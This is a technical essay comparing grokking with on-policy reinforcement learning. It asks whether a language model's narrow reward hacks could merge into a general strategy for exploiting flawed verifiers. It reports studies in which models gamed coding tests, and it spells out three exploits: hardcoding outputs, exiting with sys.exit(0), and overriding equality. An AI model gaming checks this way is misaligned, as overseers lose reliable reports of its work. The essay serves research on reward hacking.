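# Differences between grokking in supervised learning and on-policy reinforcement learning with flawed rewards

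## Grokking, and why it is compared with learning to exploit a reward

In grokking, a neural network fits its training data early by memorizing the answers, and only much later generalizes, answering correctly on examples outside that data. Researchers at OpenAI described and named the effect in January 2022. Reward hacking occurs in a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and a scoring procedure rewards some of its attempts. A model that hacks its reward has learned to get the score without doing the task.

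Some AI safety writers compare grokking with learning to exploit a reward. They worry that a model that has learned many narrow tricks, each of which works against one flawed scoring program, will with further training replace them with the general skill of working out what any scoring program checks and supplying it. Grokking looks like a precedent because the model also replaces many special cases with one general solution. How well the comparison holds depends on the conditions grokking requires and how many of them are present in reinforcement learning.

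### The original experiment

According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the OpenAI team discovered grokking by accident, when they left a small network training far past the point where engineers normally stop and found that it had begun to answer test questions correctly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) then studied the effect systematically in *Grokking*, by training networks to fill in the gaps in small mathematical tables.

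Their best-known example is division modulo 97. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap around, and x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. So 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. Excluding division by zero, there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such equations. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 49 comes after 48. Power and colleagues picked half of the equations at random for training and kept the rest for validation. The network was a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, but it had only two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting its symbol table.

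The network reached near-perfect accuracy on the training half of the data in fewer than 1,000 optimization steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalizing until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach near-perfect accuracy. This rise looks sudden on a logarithmic axis, but it took up most of the run's steps. If the run used the paper's usual batch of 512 equations per step, the network had gone through its training data about 110,000 times by the end of that rise.

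The paper's less famous results matter just as much for the comparison with reinforcement learning. The delay depended heavily on how much data the network had. On another table, which combines permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of training data increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50% when the network had only about a quarter of the table. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose together. Weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each training step, more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other adjustments the team tried. Yet the million-step run on division had no weight decay, because Power and colleagues switched it off to show how late generalization can begin. So weight decay speeds up grokking a great deal, but it isn't necessary, at least in this setting.

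Long training makes grokking possible but does not guarantee it. For example, on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorized its training examples but had not generalized by the step limit, even when trained on 95% of the table. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a similar failure in a larger network of 10.63 million parameters. After 1.5 million iterations on simple arithmetic, that network scored about 98% on problems like those in its training set but got none of the 40 held-out combinations right.

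### Reinforcement learning from a scoring program

In the division experiment, the dataset included the right answer to every training question. A language model in reinforcement learning has to produce its own attempts and learn from their scores, without right answers to copy.

In one training step, the training system draws a prompt, such as a programming problem, and the model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts. Researchers call the model the policy in this setting because training adjusts its probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A verifier scores every rollout. For code, the verifier is typically a set of software tests, and the reward is 1 if the program passes them and 0 if it doesn't. An update then changes the model's weights to make the higher-scoring rollouts more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. The next batch of rollouts comes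 from the updated policy. The training is called "on-policy" because the model learns from text written by its current version.

The update needs a number for how good each rollout was. A widely used recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If a prompt has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

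$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If one program in a group of four passes its tests and three fail, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the pass and 0.0625 for each failure. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. The passing rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. This calculation divides the sum of squared distances by the group size, following the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one less, as statisticians often do, would give advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, group size and reward diversity among the factors that affect how variable and informative the estimate is.

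In the basic version, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so the update doesn't single out the line of code that made the difference. The advantage also doesn't depend on how the program passed. If the one success in the group came from tampering with the tests, it still gets an advantage of +1.73. Such a reward is a false positive, and a specific behaviour that reliably earns false positives is an exploit.

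When all the rollouts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) When nearly all score the same, the exception gets a large advantage. A single pass among sixteen rollouts has an advantage of +3.87, whereas a pass in a group where half succeed has +1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method towards prompts on which the model almost always or almost never succeeds. An exploit that turns up in one of sixteen rollouts, on a problem the model cannot otherwise solve, is therefore strongly reinforced the first time it is rewarded.

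In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero on 32 questions per step, with 16 rollouts each, for 10,400 steps. This produced more than five million rollouts but only 1.6 passes through the questions, compared with roughly 110,000 passes in the grokking run. The training was slightly off-policy, because the team generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so the last update used text from a policy 15 updates old. The *DeepSeekMath* run made one update per batch of rollouts.

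The same *DeepSeekMath* paper has a neat way of putting supervised training and reinforcement learning side by side. In both, the direction of the update is an average over outputs of

$$\text{coefficient} \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt})$$

where π_θ is the model with weights θ, and the gradient term is the change in weights that would make that output more probable. Supervised fine-tuning draws its outputs from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. GRPO draws its outputs from the current policy, and the coefficient follows the advantage, so it may be large, small, zero or negative. A good deal follows from those two substitutions.

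### Three environments and three exploits

A small example makes the worry concrete. Suppose a model trains on three coding environments, each with a different hole in its verifier.

In the *answer-matching* environment, the tests run the program on a few fixed inputs, and the model can find out the expected outputs. It can then write a program that stores these outputs and prints the right one for each input instead of computing it.

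In the *exit-code* environment, the verifier counts a program as correct if it finishes with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success. The single line `sys.exit(0)` can end the program with that code before any check runs.

In the *comparison* environment, the tests check whether the object that the program returns is equal to the correct one. Python lets programmers redefine equality for their own objects, so a program can return an object whose equality method always returns true.

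All three tricks appeared when Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks without telling them that exploits existed. Hardcoding the expected outputs was the trick Kimi used most often. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, deliberately left the exit-code and equality holes open in programming environments where passing the tests counted four times as much as correct formatting. Each of these exploits works against rule-based verifiers, though such verifiers may well be harder to fool than neural reward models. DeepSeek's team chose rule-based verifiers for R1-Zero because, in their experience, models learn to hack neural reward models during large-scale training.

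A different model could score full marks in the same three environments by using one procedure instead of a stock of tricks. For any task, it would predict how the verifier will decide, search for the easiest output that the verifier will accept, and produce that output. From here on, "consolidation" means the replacement of separate exploits by a general exploiting strategy like this one. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) breaks an ability of this sort into measurable parts: judging whether a solution is really correct, predicting whether the flawed score will accept it, and reasoning about the gap between the two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) goes further and regards isolated hacks as already being instances of a general strategy, with the model coming to treat its evaluator as an object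 separate from the task. That is a hypothesis, and Yudelson and Ivanov interpret their own runs differently, as the learning of a toolkit rather than a general disposition.

The reward alone cannot show whether a model has stored three separate exploits or learned a general strategy for finding them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. As long as the coin stays there, an agent that runs right behaves the same as one that seeks coins. Telling the two kinds of model apart in the coding example requires a fourth environment, where none of the three tricks works but a new exploit does. For instance, it might reward speed but start its timer only after the program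 has had a chance to prepare its answers. A model with three stored exploits would have to attempt the task honestly or fail, while a model with the general strategy would investigate how the timer works. The fourth environment tests whether exploiting generalizes, as the held-back half of the table did for division.

### The analogy as an argument

Put as an argument, the comparison runs as follows.

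1. In both settings a model can reach a full training score in more than one way: with many separate pieces (memorized equations, narrow exploits) or with one mechanism that covers them all (a circuit that actually divides, a general exploiting strategy).
2. The pieces come first, because the model can learn each of them independently, while the general mechanism pays off only once most of its parts are in place.
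3. Some pressure in training goes on favouring the general mechanism even after the score has stopped improving.
4. So if training continues for long enough, the general mechanism takes over, and the first outward sign is success on cases that were never in training.

The conclusion has been observed in experiments on division modulo 97, and researchers disagree only about which pressure drives the third step. Every step is still unsettled when the argument is applied to learning to exploit a reward.

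The first step of the comparison is looser than it looks, because a memorized equation gives the answer for only one cell of the table, whereas `sys.exit(0)` works on every problem in the exit-code environment. An exploit is a rule that works over a limited range of problems. The closest parallel in the work of Power and colleagues is an operation that divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even. The network generalized on that table by learning a mixture of rules and applying each where it fit, as the data required. A model may likewise settle on one exploit for each environment and recognize which environment it is in, and it is not obvious that anything would make it generalize further.

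Reinforcement learning with a flawed reward allows a third kind of solution. A network trained on the division table can memorize it or learn to divide, and learning to divide is the intended result. A coding model can memorize individual exploits, learn to exploit in general, or learn to program. If the model can solve the problems, honest programming earns full reward in all three environments and in the fourth. So even if training favours general mechanisms over collections of special cases, that alone doesn't determine which of the two general mechanisms the model will learn.

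### An earlier version, and a reply to it

This use of grokking predates most experiments on reward hacking in language models. In December 2022, a contributor to an online forum on AI alignment described a similar scenario for optimizers in general. The contributor was worried about a "mesa-optimizer", a part of a trained network that itself searches for plans to reach some goal, which may differ from the training goal.

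The story starts with a reinforcement learner that has memorized a very complicated optimal policy for a richly structured environment and continues to train. A small circuit forms in the network that detects regularities and uses them to plan. At first, its plans match the memorized policy only in easy situations. Training also mildly favours simplicity, so the circuit can replace the memorized behaviour in those situations if that behaviour is more complex than the circuit and the rule for when to use it combined. As the circuit gets better at planning, it matches the memorized policy in more situations and takes over more of them. The network's outward behaviour in training need not change at any point. Because training selected the circuit only for agreeing with the memorized policy, its aims outside the situations seen in training could be almost anything.

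The forum story becomes the argument above if a general exploiting strategy replaces the planner and a collection of exploits replaces the memorized policy. The substitution weakens the argument, because the forum story begins with a policy so intricate that nearly any compact planner would be simpler. Here, the three exploits are only one or a few lines each, while a mechanism that can analyse an unfamiliar verifier is surely intricate.

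A commenter objected to the use of grokking. The commenter wrote that the setups in which researchers see grokking differ materially from the training of large language models, so the grokking work does not supply a mechanism for the story. The commenter still thought grokking hints at something more basic about learning. In this view, simple and general solutions often exist but require many components of a network to line up, and both deliberate measures such as weight decay and side effects of the training procedure favour these solutions once there is enough data.

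The commenter's objection has held up fairly well, except in its crudest form, that nothing like grokking occurs in large models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) studied language models of practical size during pretraining, the initial phase of learning to predict text, in which a model sees most of its data about once. It found that these models also move from memorization to generalization, but at different times for different groups of data, whereas the small networks had switched all at once. If exploits behaved like that, we would expect different exploits to broaden at different times, with no single step at which a model becomes a general exploiter. However, pretraining is still supervised learning on text that somebody else wrote. It lacks the false positives, the self-generated data and the advantages that fall to zero when all rollouts agree, so the objection applies more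 strongly to reinforcement learning than to the case it was made about.

### What would weaken or strengthen the argument

It is easy to find differences between a tiny transformer learning division and a large model learning to pass software tests. It is harder to tell whether each one weakens or strengthens the argument, partly because a difference can make the two processes less alike and still make the feared outcome, consolidation, more likely. Because the outcome is what matters, a difference *weakens* the argument if it makes consolidation less likely or delays it past the point where real training runs stop, and *strengthens* it if it makes consolidation more likely or brings it forward.

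Other differences change the cause but leave the outcome and its timing roughly the same. Suppose that the model in the example keeps meeting new coding environments, and that it finds the flaw in each new verifier sooner with the general strategy than with its stored tricks. Reward would then favour the general strategy directly, even without the pressure towards simplicity that researchers usually invoke to explain grokking. The resulting model might be much the same, but repairing the verifiers might prevent it, while turning off weight decay would not.

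## Why networks grok, and the five conditions this requires

Weight decay is the best-known candidate for the pressure in the third step of the argument. Researchers developed this explanation in 2022 and 2023 using small networks trained on arithmetic. Later researchers have kept much of this account but have found other pressures that can have the same effect.

### Two circuits for one table

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network switches to when it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and reverse-engineered the circuit that produced the answers. A circuit here means a part of the network that carries out one computation.

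The general circuit places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotating. For a chosen frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, and the network represents it by the sine and cosine of that angle. It combines these values for a and b using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines, which gives the angle of the sum. Each possible answer c then gets a score of roughly

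$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would barely separate neighbouring answers, since with k = 1 an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. When Nanda and colleagues deleted these frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance, and when they deleted everything else, it improved slightly. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats this circular representation as established and studies how training produces it.

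Once they knew the circuit, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much it contributed to the network's performance throughout training. For about 1,400 passes through the data, the network only memorized. From then until about pass 9,400, the general circuit grew and accounted for more of the performance on the training examples, while training loss and test loss both stayed flat. Test loss fell only in the last stage, which ran to about pass 14,000, as the network lost what it had memorized. The sudden jump therefore came at the end of a gradual process that the usual accuracy curves did not show. If exploits merged in the same way, a test on unfamiliar environments could show no sign of the general strategy for most of the time it was forming.

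### Why the network switches

A network with perfect training accuracy can still reduce its training loss. It gives every possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and the loss depends on how far the right answer's logit is ahead of the others. If it leads each of the 112 wrong answers by m, the loss is ln(1 + 112e^(−m)). Raising the lead from 10 to 15 leaves accuracy at 100% but cuts the loss from about 0.005 to about 0.00003. But larger logits generally require larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. Training therefore settles where the growth in weights from reducing the loss balances the shrinkage from weight decay.

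Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking by this balance. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The memorizing circuit forms first because the network learns it faster. The general circuit forms later but needs less norm to produce the same logits, so training can lower the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one. Accuracy on new examples rises once the general circuit dominates the output.

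To check that these ingredients are enough, they built a toy model from two fixed lookup tables and let gradient descent adjust the strength of each. One table, the general one, was right everywhere, and the other was right only on the training examples. The toy model grokked when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn. When the general table was less efficient, test loss never came down. When both tables were equally fast to learn, test loss fell along with training loss.

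In their toy model, Varma and colleagues made a table slow to learn by defining its strength as the product of two numbers, one of which started very small. Neither number has much effect until the other has grown, which is a simple version of the idea that a general mechanism helps only when most of its parts are in place. They assumed this slowness in the toy model, and they list why general circuits develop more slowly in real networks as an unsolved question.

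### Why memorizing gets more expensive

Whether the general circuit or memorization needs less total squared weight depends on the number of training examples. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the network stores each memorized sum in its own weights, and that each one adds 1 unit to the total squared weight. Suppose also that the general circuit, which adds by rotation, needs 1,400 units however many sums are in the training set, because it always needs positions for 113 numbers and a way to read off 113 answers.

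| Training examples | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the general circuit | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 700 | 1,400 | memorizing, by 700 |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | neither |
| 1,401 | 1,401 | 1,400 | general, by 1 |
| 3,830 (30% of the table) | 3,830 | 1,400 | general, by 2,430 |

Each new example increases the weight norm needed for memorizing but not for the general circuit, which already gets the example right. Varma and colleagues define the critical dataset size as the number of examples at which the two need the same norm. In their experiments, also on addition modulo 113, they estimated it at somewhat under 1,500 examples.

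The measurements match the predicted pattern, although the norm needed to memorize more examples need not rise linearly. To isolate memorization, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which no rule can predict, and found that the norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples. In networks that had only the general circuit, it stayed flat. The norm needed varied a good deal with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks needed less than some of the general ones.

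The theory also predicted two effects that nobody had reported. First, a network that has grokked should return to memorizing if it continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, because memorizing is then more efficient again. Varma and colleagues observed this and named it "ungrokking". Accuracy on new examples fell from 100% to nearly zero, with a sharp threshold in the size of the subset. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay, as expected if weight decay determines how fast the network changes and the relative efficiency of the two circuits determines the direction. Second, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size can settle on a mixture of both circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs did, one of them with 83% accuracy on new examples.

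Ungrokking shows that a network can lose a general solution it has learned. If the same efficiency trade-off applied to a model that exploits its reward, the model would have to train against enough different verifiers for a general exploiting strategy to stay more efficient than separate tricks, and training on a narrower set of tasks could bring the tricks back.

Varma and colleagues say that this account relies on a gap between the two kinds of circuit, with nothing of intermediate efficiency and generality. But exploits that work throughout one environment, such as `sys.exit(0)`, fall in that gap. These intermediate solutions make a sharp switch harder to predict, and a series of smaller mergers seems at least as likely.

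### Weight norm and the starting point

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), published a year before the work on efficiency, explained grokking through the weight norm of the whole network. The researchers held the norm at different values and recorded the losses the network could reach. As the norm increased, training loss fell and then stayed near zero, forming an L-shaped curve. Test loss formed a U-shaped curve, lowest in a middle range of norms. A network that starts with too large a norm can therefore fit its training data without reaching the range where it would generalize. Weight decay then slowly lowers the norm into that range, and this takes longer when the decay is weaker.

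Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on purpose. They trained a network with larger initial weights than usual on 1,000 of the 60,000 images in a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and its accuracy on new images rose long after it had fitted the training images. They found weaker versions of the effect with film reviews and the properties of molecules. Conversely, holding the norm of the weights at a small value nearly eliminated the delay on arithmetic. They argue that grokking is uncommon outside arithmetic because standard starting weights are usually small enough for a network to generalize without a long delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) continues this line of work and gives a delay of zero if the memorizing and general solutions coincide.

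### A proof in ridge regression

These explanations rested on experiments and informal arguments until *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a classical statistical method that fits a linear formula while penalizing large weights. The proof covers all three stages: an early fit to the training data, a long period of poor predictions on new data, and eventual generalization.

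The mechanism is easiest to see in the simplest case, where the correct output is always zero. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights with random starting values and 100 training examples. The examples constrain the weights in only 100 directions, and gradient descent quickly corrects the errors there. It leaves the random starting values in the other 900 directions unchanged because they don't affect training error. A new example will generally involve some of these directions, so the model gets it wrong. Only weight decay shrinks the leftover values. With a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, as in many of the experiments, each step shrinks them by 0.01%, so they take about 6,900 steps to halve.

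The delay is therefore adjustable. Xu and colleagues proved that a small enough weight decay makes the delay arbitrarily long, and stronger decay shortens it until it disappears. Larger starting weights lengthen it. In experiments, two-layer neural networks responded to these settings in much the same way. Xu and colleagues conclude that grokking results from particular training conditions and can be avoided without changing the architecture or the learning algorithm.

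The proof also shows that a late jump in accuracy is, on its own, poor evidence that a network has found a new general mechanism. The model in the proof generalizes late without learning an algorithm or containing a second circuit that competes with a memorizing one. The delay occurs because a slow pressure must first remove whatever the training data left unconstrained. In arithmetic networks, the evidence for a general mechanism comes from inspecting the circuits, and a claim that exploits had merged would need similar evidence.

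### Grokking without weight decay

The million-step run on division had no weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. Varma and colleagues called this the biggest limitation of their account and guessed that gradient descent has some built-in tendency with a similar effect. The evidence at the time was mixed, since the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition did not grok without an explicit pressure such as weight decay. Replacing weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, produced grokking in all three runs at two of the three settings they tried. A penalty that pushes individual weights towards zero never did, perhaps because the rotation circuit needs its computation spread over many neurons. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) notes that delayed generalization does arise on other problems under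 penalties that favour sparse weights. The effect of a pressure therefore depends on whether it happens to favour the general solution to the task.

The training loss can supply the pressure. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies a linear classifier that separates two groups of points, trained by plain gradient descent without weight decay. The loss shrinks exponentially as an example gets further onto the correct side of the boundary, but never reaches zero, so the weights keep changing after every training example is classified correctly. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary have nearly all the influence, and if one group has more of them, they push the boundary off centre. The boundary's distance from its correct position is the size of an offset term divided by the weight norm. The offset stays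 bounded while the norm grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so the error disappears, but extremely slowly, since going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles the logarithm. In this model the weight norm rises as generalization improves, the opposite of what happens in *Omnigrok*.

Another source of pressure is error that memorizing cannot remove. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a model that sorts examples into two classes. Each example has one very faint feature that gives the class exactly, and many features that are pure noise. The model quickly fits the training labels by using chance patterns in the noise, but it is slow to learn to use the faint feature.

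One of their settings has 400 examples and 360 noise features. The noise can account for about nine-tenths of the variation in the labels, enough to classify nearly every training example correctly. The remaining tenth of the squared error keeps pushing the model towards the faint feature, and it eventually classifies new examples perfectly, even without weight decay. When there are more noise features than examples, the noise can fit the labels exactly, so no error remains to drive further learning and accuracy on new examples stays at chance.

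Weight decay can hurt generalization in this model. When the real feature has a strength of 0.01, the two weights that multiply it must have a product of 100 to use it fully. If both weights are 10, their squares add up to 200. By the formulas in the analysis, the squared weights on the noise add up to only about 9, so weight decay penalizes the general solution much more. The model can still come to favor that solution because it removes error that fitting the noise cannot, but with a weight decay of 0.001, the model never reached the target of 95% accuracy on new examples.

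These linear models are far simpler than a transformer, and Gning and Dohmatob gave their model the useful feature instead of having it learn one. But the models are counterexamples to the claim that grokking always needs weight decay or always ends in smaller weights. So in reinforcement learning, knowing that a training recipe uses no weight decay would not be enough to tell whether exploits can merge. We would also need to know what else moves the weights, and in which direction.

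### More data can slow generalization down

According to the work on critical dataset size, more data makes the general solution more efficient relative to memorization. In most grokking experiments, it also shortens the delay before generalization. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 10% or 20% of the addition table, the networks did not generalize within 40,000 passes. They generalized after a delay with 30 to 50% of the table, and immediately with 60% or more. The 20% runs had about 2,550 examples, well above the critical size that Varma and colleagues estimated for the same task. If that estimate carries over, the general circuit was already the more efficient one, and the runs were too short to reach it.

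The pattern has exceptions. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in the table of scores that biologists use to align two strings of genetic letters. The models needed the fewest updates to reach high accuracy on new strings when they had an intermediate amount of data, and larger datasets slowed them down. There was no comparable slowdown in three-digit multiplication, where more data helped up to a point and then made little difference.

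To see how memorizing and rule learning overlap, So and colleagues attached four random bits to each answer in the alignment task. No rule predicts these bits, so the model can only memorize them. With larger datasets, the models learned the score tables before the much shorter random bits, and accuracy on new strings began to rise while memorization was still incomplete. Networks therefore don't always finish memorizing before they start learning the rule.

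Their explanation for the slowdown comes from a simpler task, in which each cell in a row of zeros and ones takes a new value that depends on its two neighbours. The new value is 1 if exactly one neighbour is 1, so neither neighbour alone predicts the result. In a small sample, however, one neighbour will happen to predict it slightly better than chance, which gives the model something to start learning from. This accidental correlation shrinks as the sample grows. When So and colleagues trained on unbalanced rows, the model learned the rule faster, even though they tested it on balanced ones. They have not measured comparable signals in the alignment task, so the explanation there is still a conjecture.

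In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) argue that a mismatch between the training and test data causes grokking, and that scarce data matters only because small samples happen to create this mismatch. In artificial datasets with several subclasses in each class, they produced late generalization by including only a few examples of some subclasses, even when data was otherwise plentiful. When they removed a subclass completely, the late improvement did not occur. Their account doesn't explain what moves the weights after the network has fitted the training data. It does suggest that we may learn more about exploits from the number of coding tasks of each kind in training than from the total number.

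### The five conditions

Taken together, this work gives five conditions for grokking. The list omits the slower learning of the general solution because that affects only when the network learns that solution. Some of the conditions are necessary and others are just usual, and they fail in different ways.

1. The same data keep returning. In small networks this is necessary for a delay. On three tasks where Nanda and colleagues supplied new examples at every step, training and test loss fell together, because a network cannot do well on examples it has yet to see by memorizing old ones. It still learned the general solution, so without this condition generalization may come earlier. Pretraining complicates the picture, since large language models show delayed generalization on data they see about once.

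2. The narrow solution fits the signal completely. This is usual but not necessary. High training accuracy is part of the definition of grokking, but some error can remain behind it, and in the model of Gning and Dohmatob that error is what drives the network on to the general solution.

3. Some pressure acts on the weights after that. This is necessary, because a network whose weights have stopped changing keeps whatever solution it has. Weight decay is only the usual source. Dropout, a loss that never quite reaches zero and error left over from an incomplete fit can all take its place.

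4. One shared solution is cheaper than many narrow ones. This is necessary if "cheaper" means favoured by whichever pressure is acting. The usual meaning, smaller weights, is not. If the condition fails, longer training doesn't help, and a network that has already generalized can go back to its narrow solution.

5. Training lasts long enough. This is necessary, but no fixed number of steps is enough for every case. The addition network needed about 14,000 passes through its data, whereas some of the runs that Varma and colleagues made near the critical dataset size hovered at middling accuracy for millions. A run that stops early keeps its narrow solution even if a cheaper general one exists.

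## Training data that the model produces itself

The first condition for grokking is repeated training on the same data. In the division experiment, the model trained on each equation and its answer about 110,000 times. In reinforcement learning, the prompts usually come from a fixed set, but the model writes new rollouts each time a prompt is repeated.

Even the prompts repeat much less often than in a grokking experiment. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained for up to 50 passes through a set of school mathematics problems, but the larger models made only about five passes through their prompts (1,000 steps of 256 prompts from a pool of about 50,000). Studies of reward hacking are similar. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses 1,461 programming tasks for 500 steps, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) induces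 reward hacking with a single pass through 103 problems. The environments can also change, because developers repair verifiers when they notice an exploit.

### Why a rare behaviour gets so little gradient

When the model writes its own data, training can reinforce a behaviour only after it occurs. Suppose that a behaviour, such as ending a program with `sys.exit(0)`, has probability p, and that p depends on a single logit z through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A small increase in z then raises p by about p(1 − p) times that increase.

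In supervised training on examples of the behaviour, each update increases ln p. The slope of ln p with respect to z is (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p. The gradient is therefore largest when the behaviour is absent, and it shrinks as the model learns.

Reinforcement learning increases the average reward instead. If rollouts with the behaviour get reward r₁ and the others get r₀, the average is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀, and its slope is

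$$p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0)$$

The additional factor of p appears because only a fraction p of the model's rollouts contain the behaviour. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) times the reward difference. The division cancels the reward difference and leaves √(p(1 − p)), so at the same p, an exploit that earns slightly more reward than the alternatives is reinforced as strongly as one that earns much more.

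| Probability of the behaviour | Supervised gradient | Policy gradient (reward difference of 1) | Policy gradient divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The last column applies to groups large enough to measure the spread of rewards accurately. With 16 rollouts per prompt and a probability of 0.001, about 98% of groups don't contain the behaviour and contribute nothing, so the average push falls to about 0.004.

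If the logit moves at a speed equal to the gradient, supervised training takes about 8 units of time to raise the behaviour from 0.1% to 50% of outputs. The policy gradient takes about 63 units with the division by the standard deviation and 1,013 without it. Without the division, about nine-tenths of the time is spent going from 0.1% to 1%. The exploit rate would therefore stay nearly flat for a long time and then climb steeply. This would look much like grokking, although the calculation includes no memorization of answers or merging of exploits. A late, sudden rise in exploiting is therefore weak evidence of consolidation.

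In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) derived the factors 1 − p and p(1 − p) for a small decision problem in which one network learns the right action for several situations. They traced the extra p in the second factor to on-policy data. When the network learned from its own choices, it often got stuck on long plateaus. The plateaus disappeared when it learned from random choices or from the right answers.

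Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that reinforcement learning can fail even without bad luck in sampling. They trained classifiers with the exact average gradient, as if the model had tried every label, and included examples whose right label it had learned to consider improbable. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training succeeded quickly. The optimizer Adam didn't help, because it rescales the update for a whole batch, and those examples still contribute only a tiny share of it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar contrast on a large set of photographs. A classifier improved steadily when it trained on the right labels, but made little progress from a low starting accuracy when it only got a reward for guessing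 correctly.

A little supervised training can move a behaviour out of this flat region. On one question-answering dataset, Razin and colleagues used 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual supervised steps before reinforcement learning. The model then reached 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised training. Experiments on reward hacking often give exploits a similar head start. Both *Shallow Beliefs* and *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* include runs that describe the exploits in the prompt and others that first train the model on documents about them. The speed at which exploits appear in these experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a model would find them by chance.

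### How a found exploit crowds out its rivals

Once an exploit is common enough to appear regularly, the same factor of p works in its favour. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analysed two solutions that both get full reward but have different probabilities, π₁ and π₂. Under GRPO, the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio at each step is

$$\eta\, A^{+} K\, (\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

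where η is the step size, K is the number of rollouts and A⁺ is the advantage that both solutions receive. The more common solution gains on the other, and the gap between them widens faster as it grows.

Suppose that in the exit-code environment the model writes `sys.exit(0)` by habit in 20% of rollouts and uses the general exploiting strategy in 0.5%. A group of 16 rollouts then contains 3.2 examples of the habit on average and 0.08 of the general strategy. The verifier gives both full reward, so the habit gets 40 times as much reinforcement because it appears 40 times as often. Lochab and colleagues find that a solution with a probability far below 1/K, where K is the group size, is unlikely to recover because most groups don't include it. At 0.5%, the general strategy is missing from about 92% of groups of 16. In their controlled experiment, three outputs earned full reward, and the one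 that was most probable at the start ended up with nearly all the probability. When the three started with equal probability, which one came to dominate was arbitrary.

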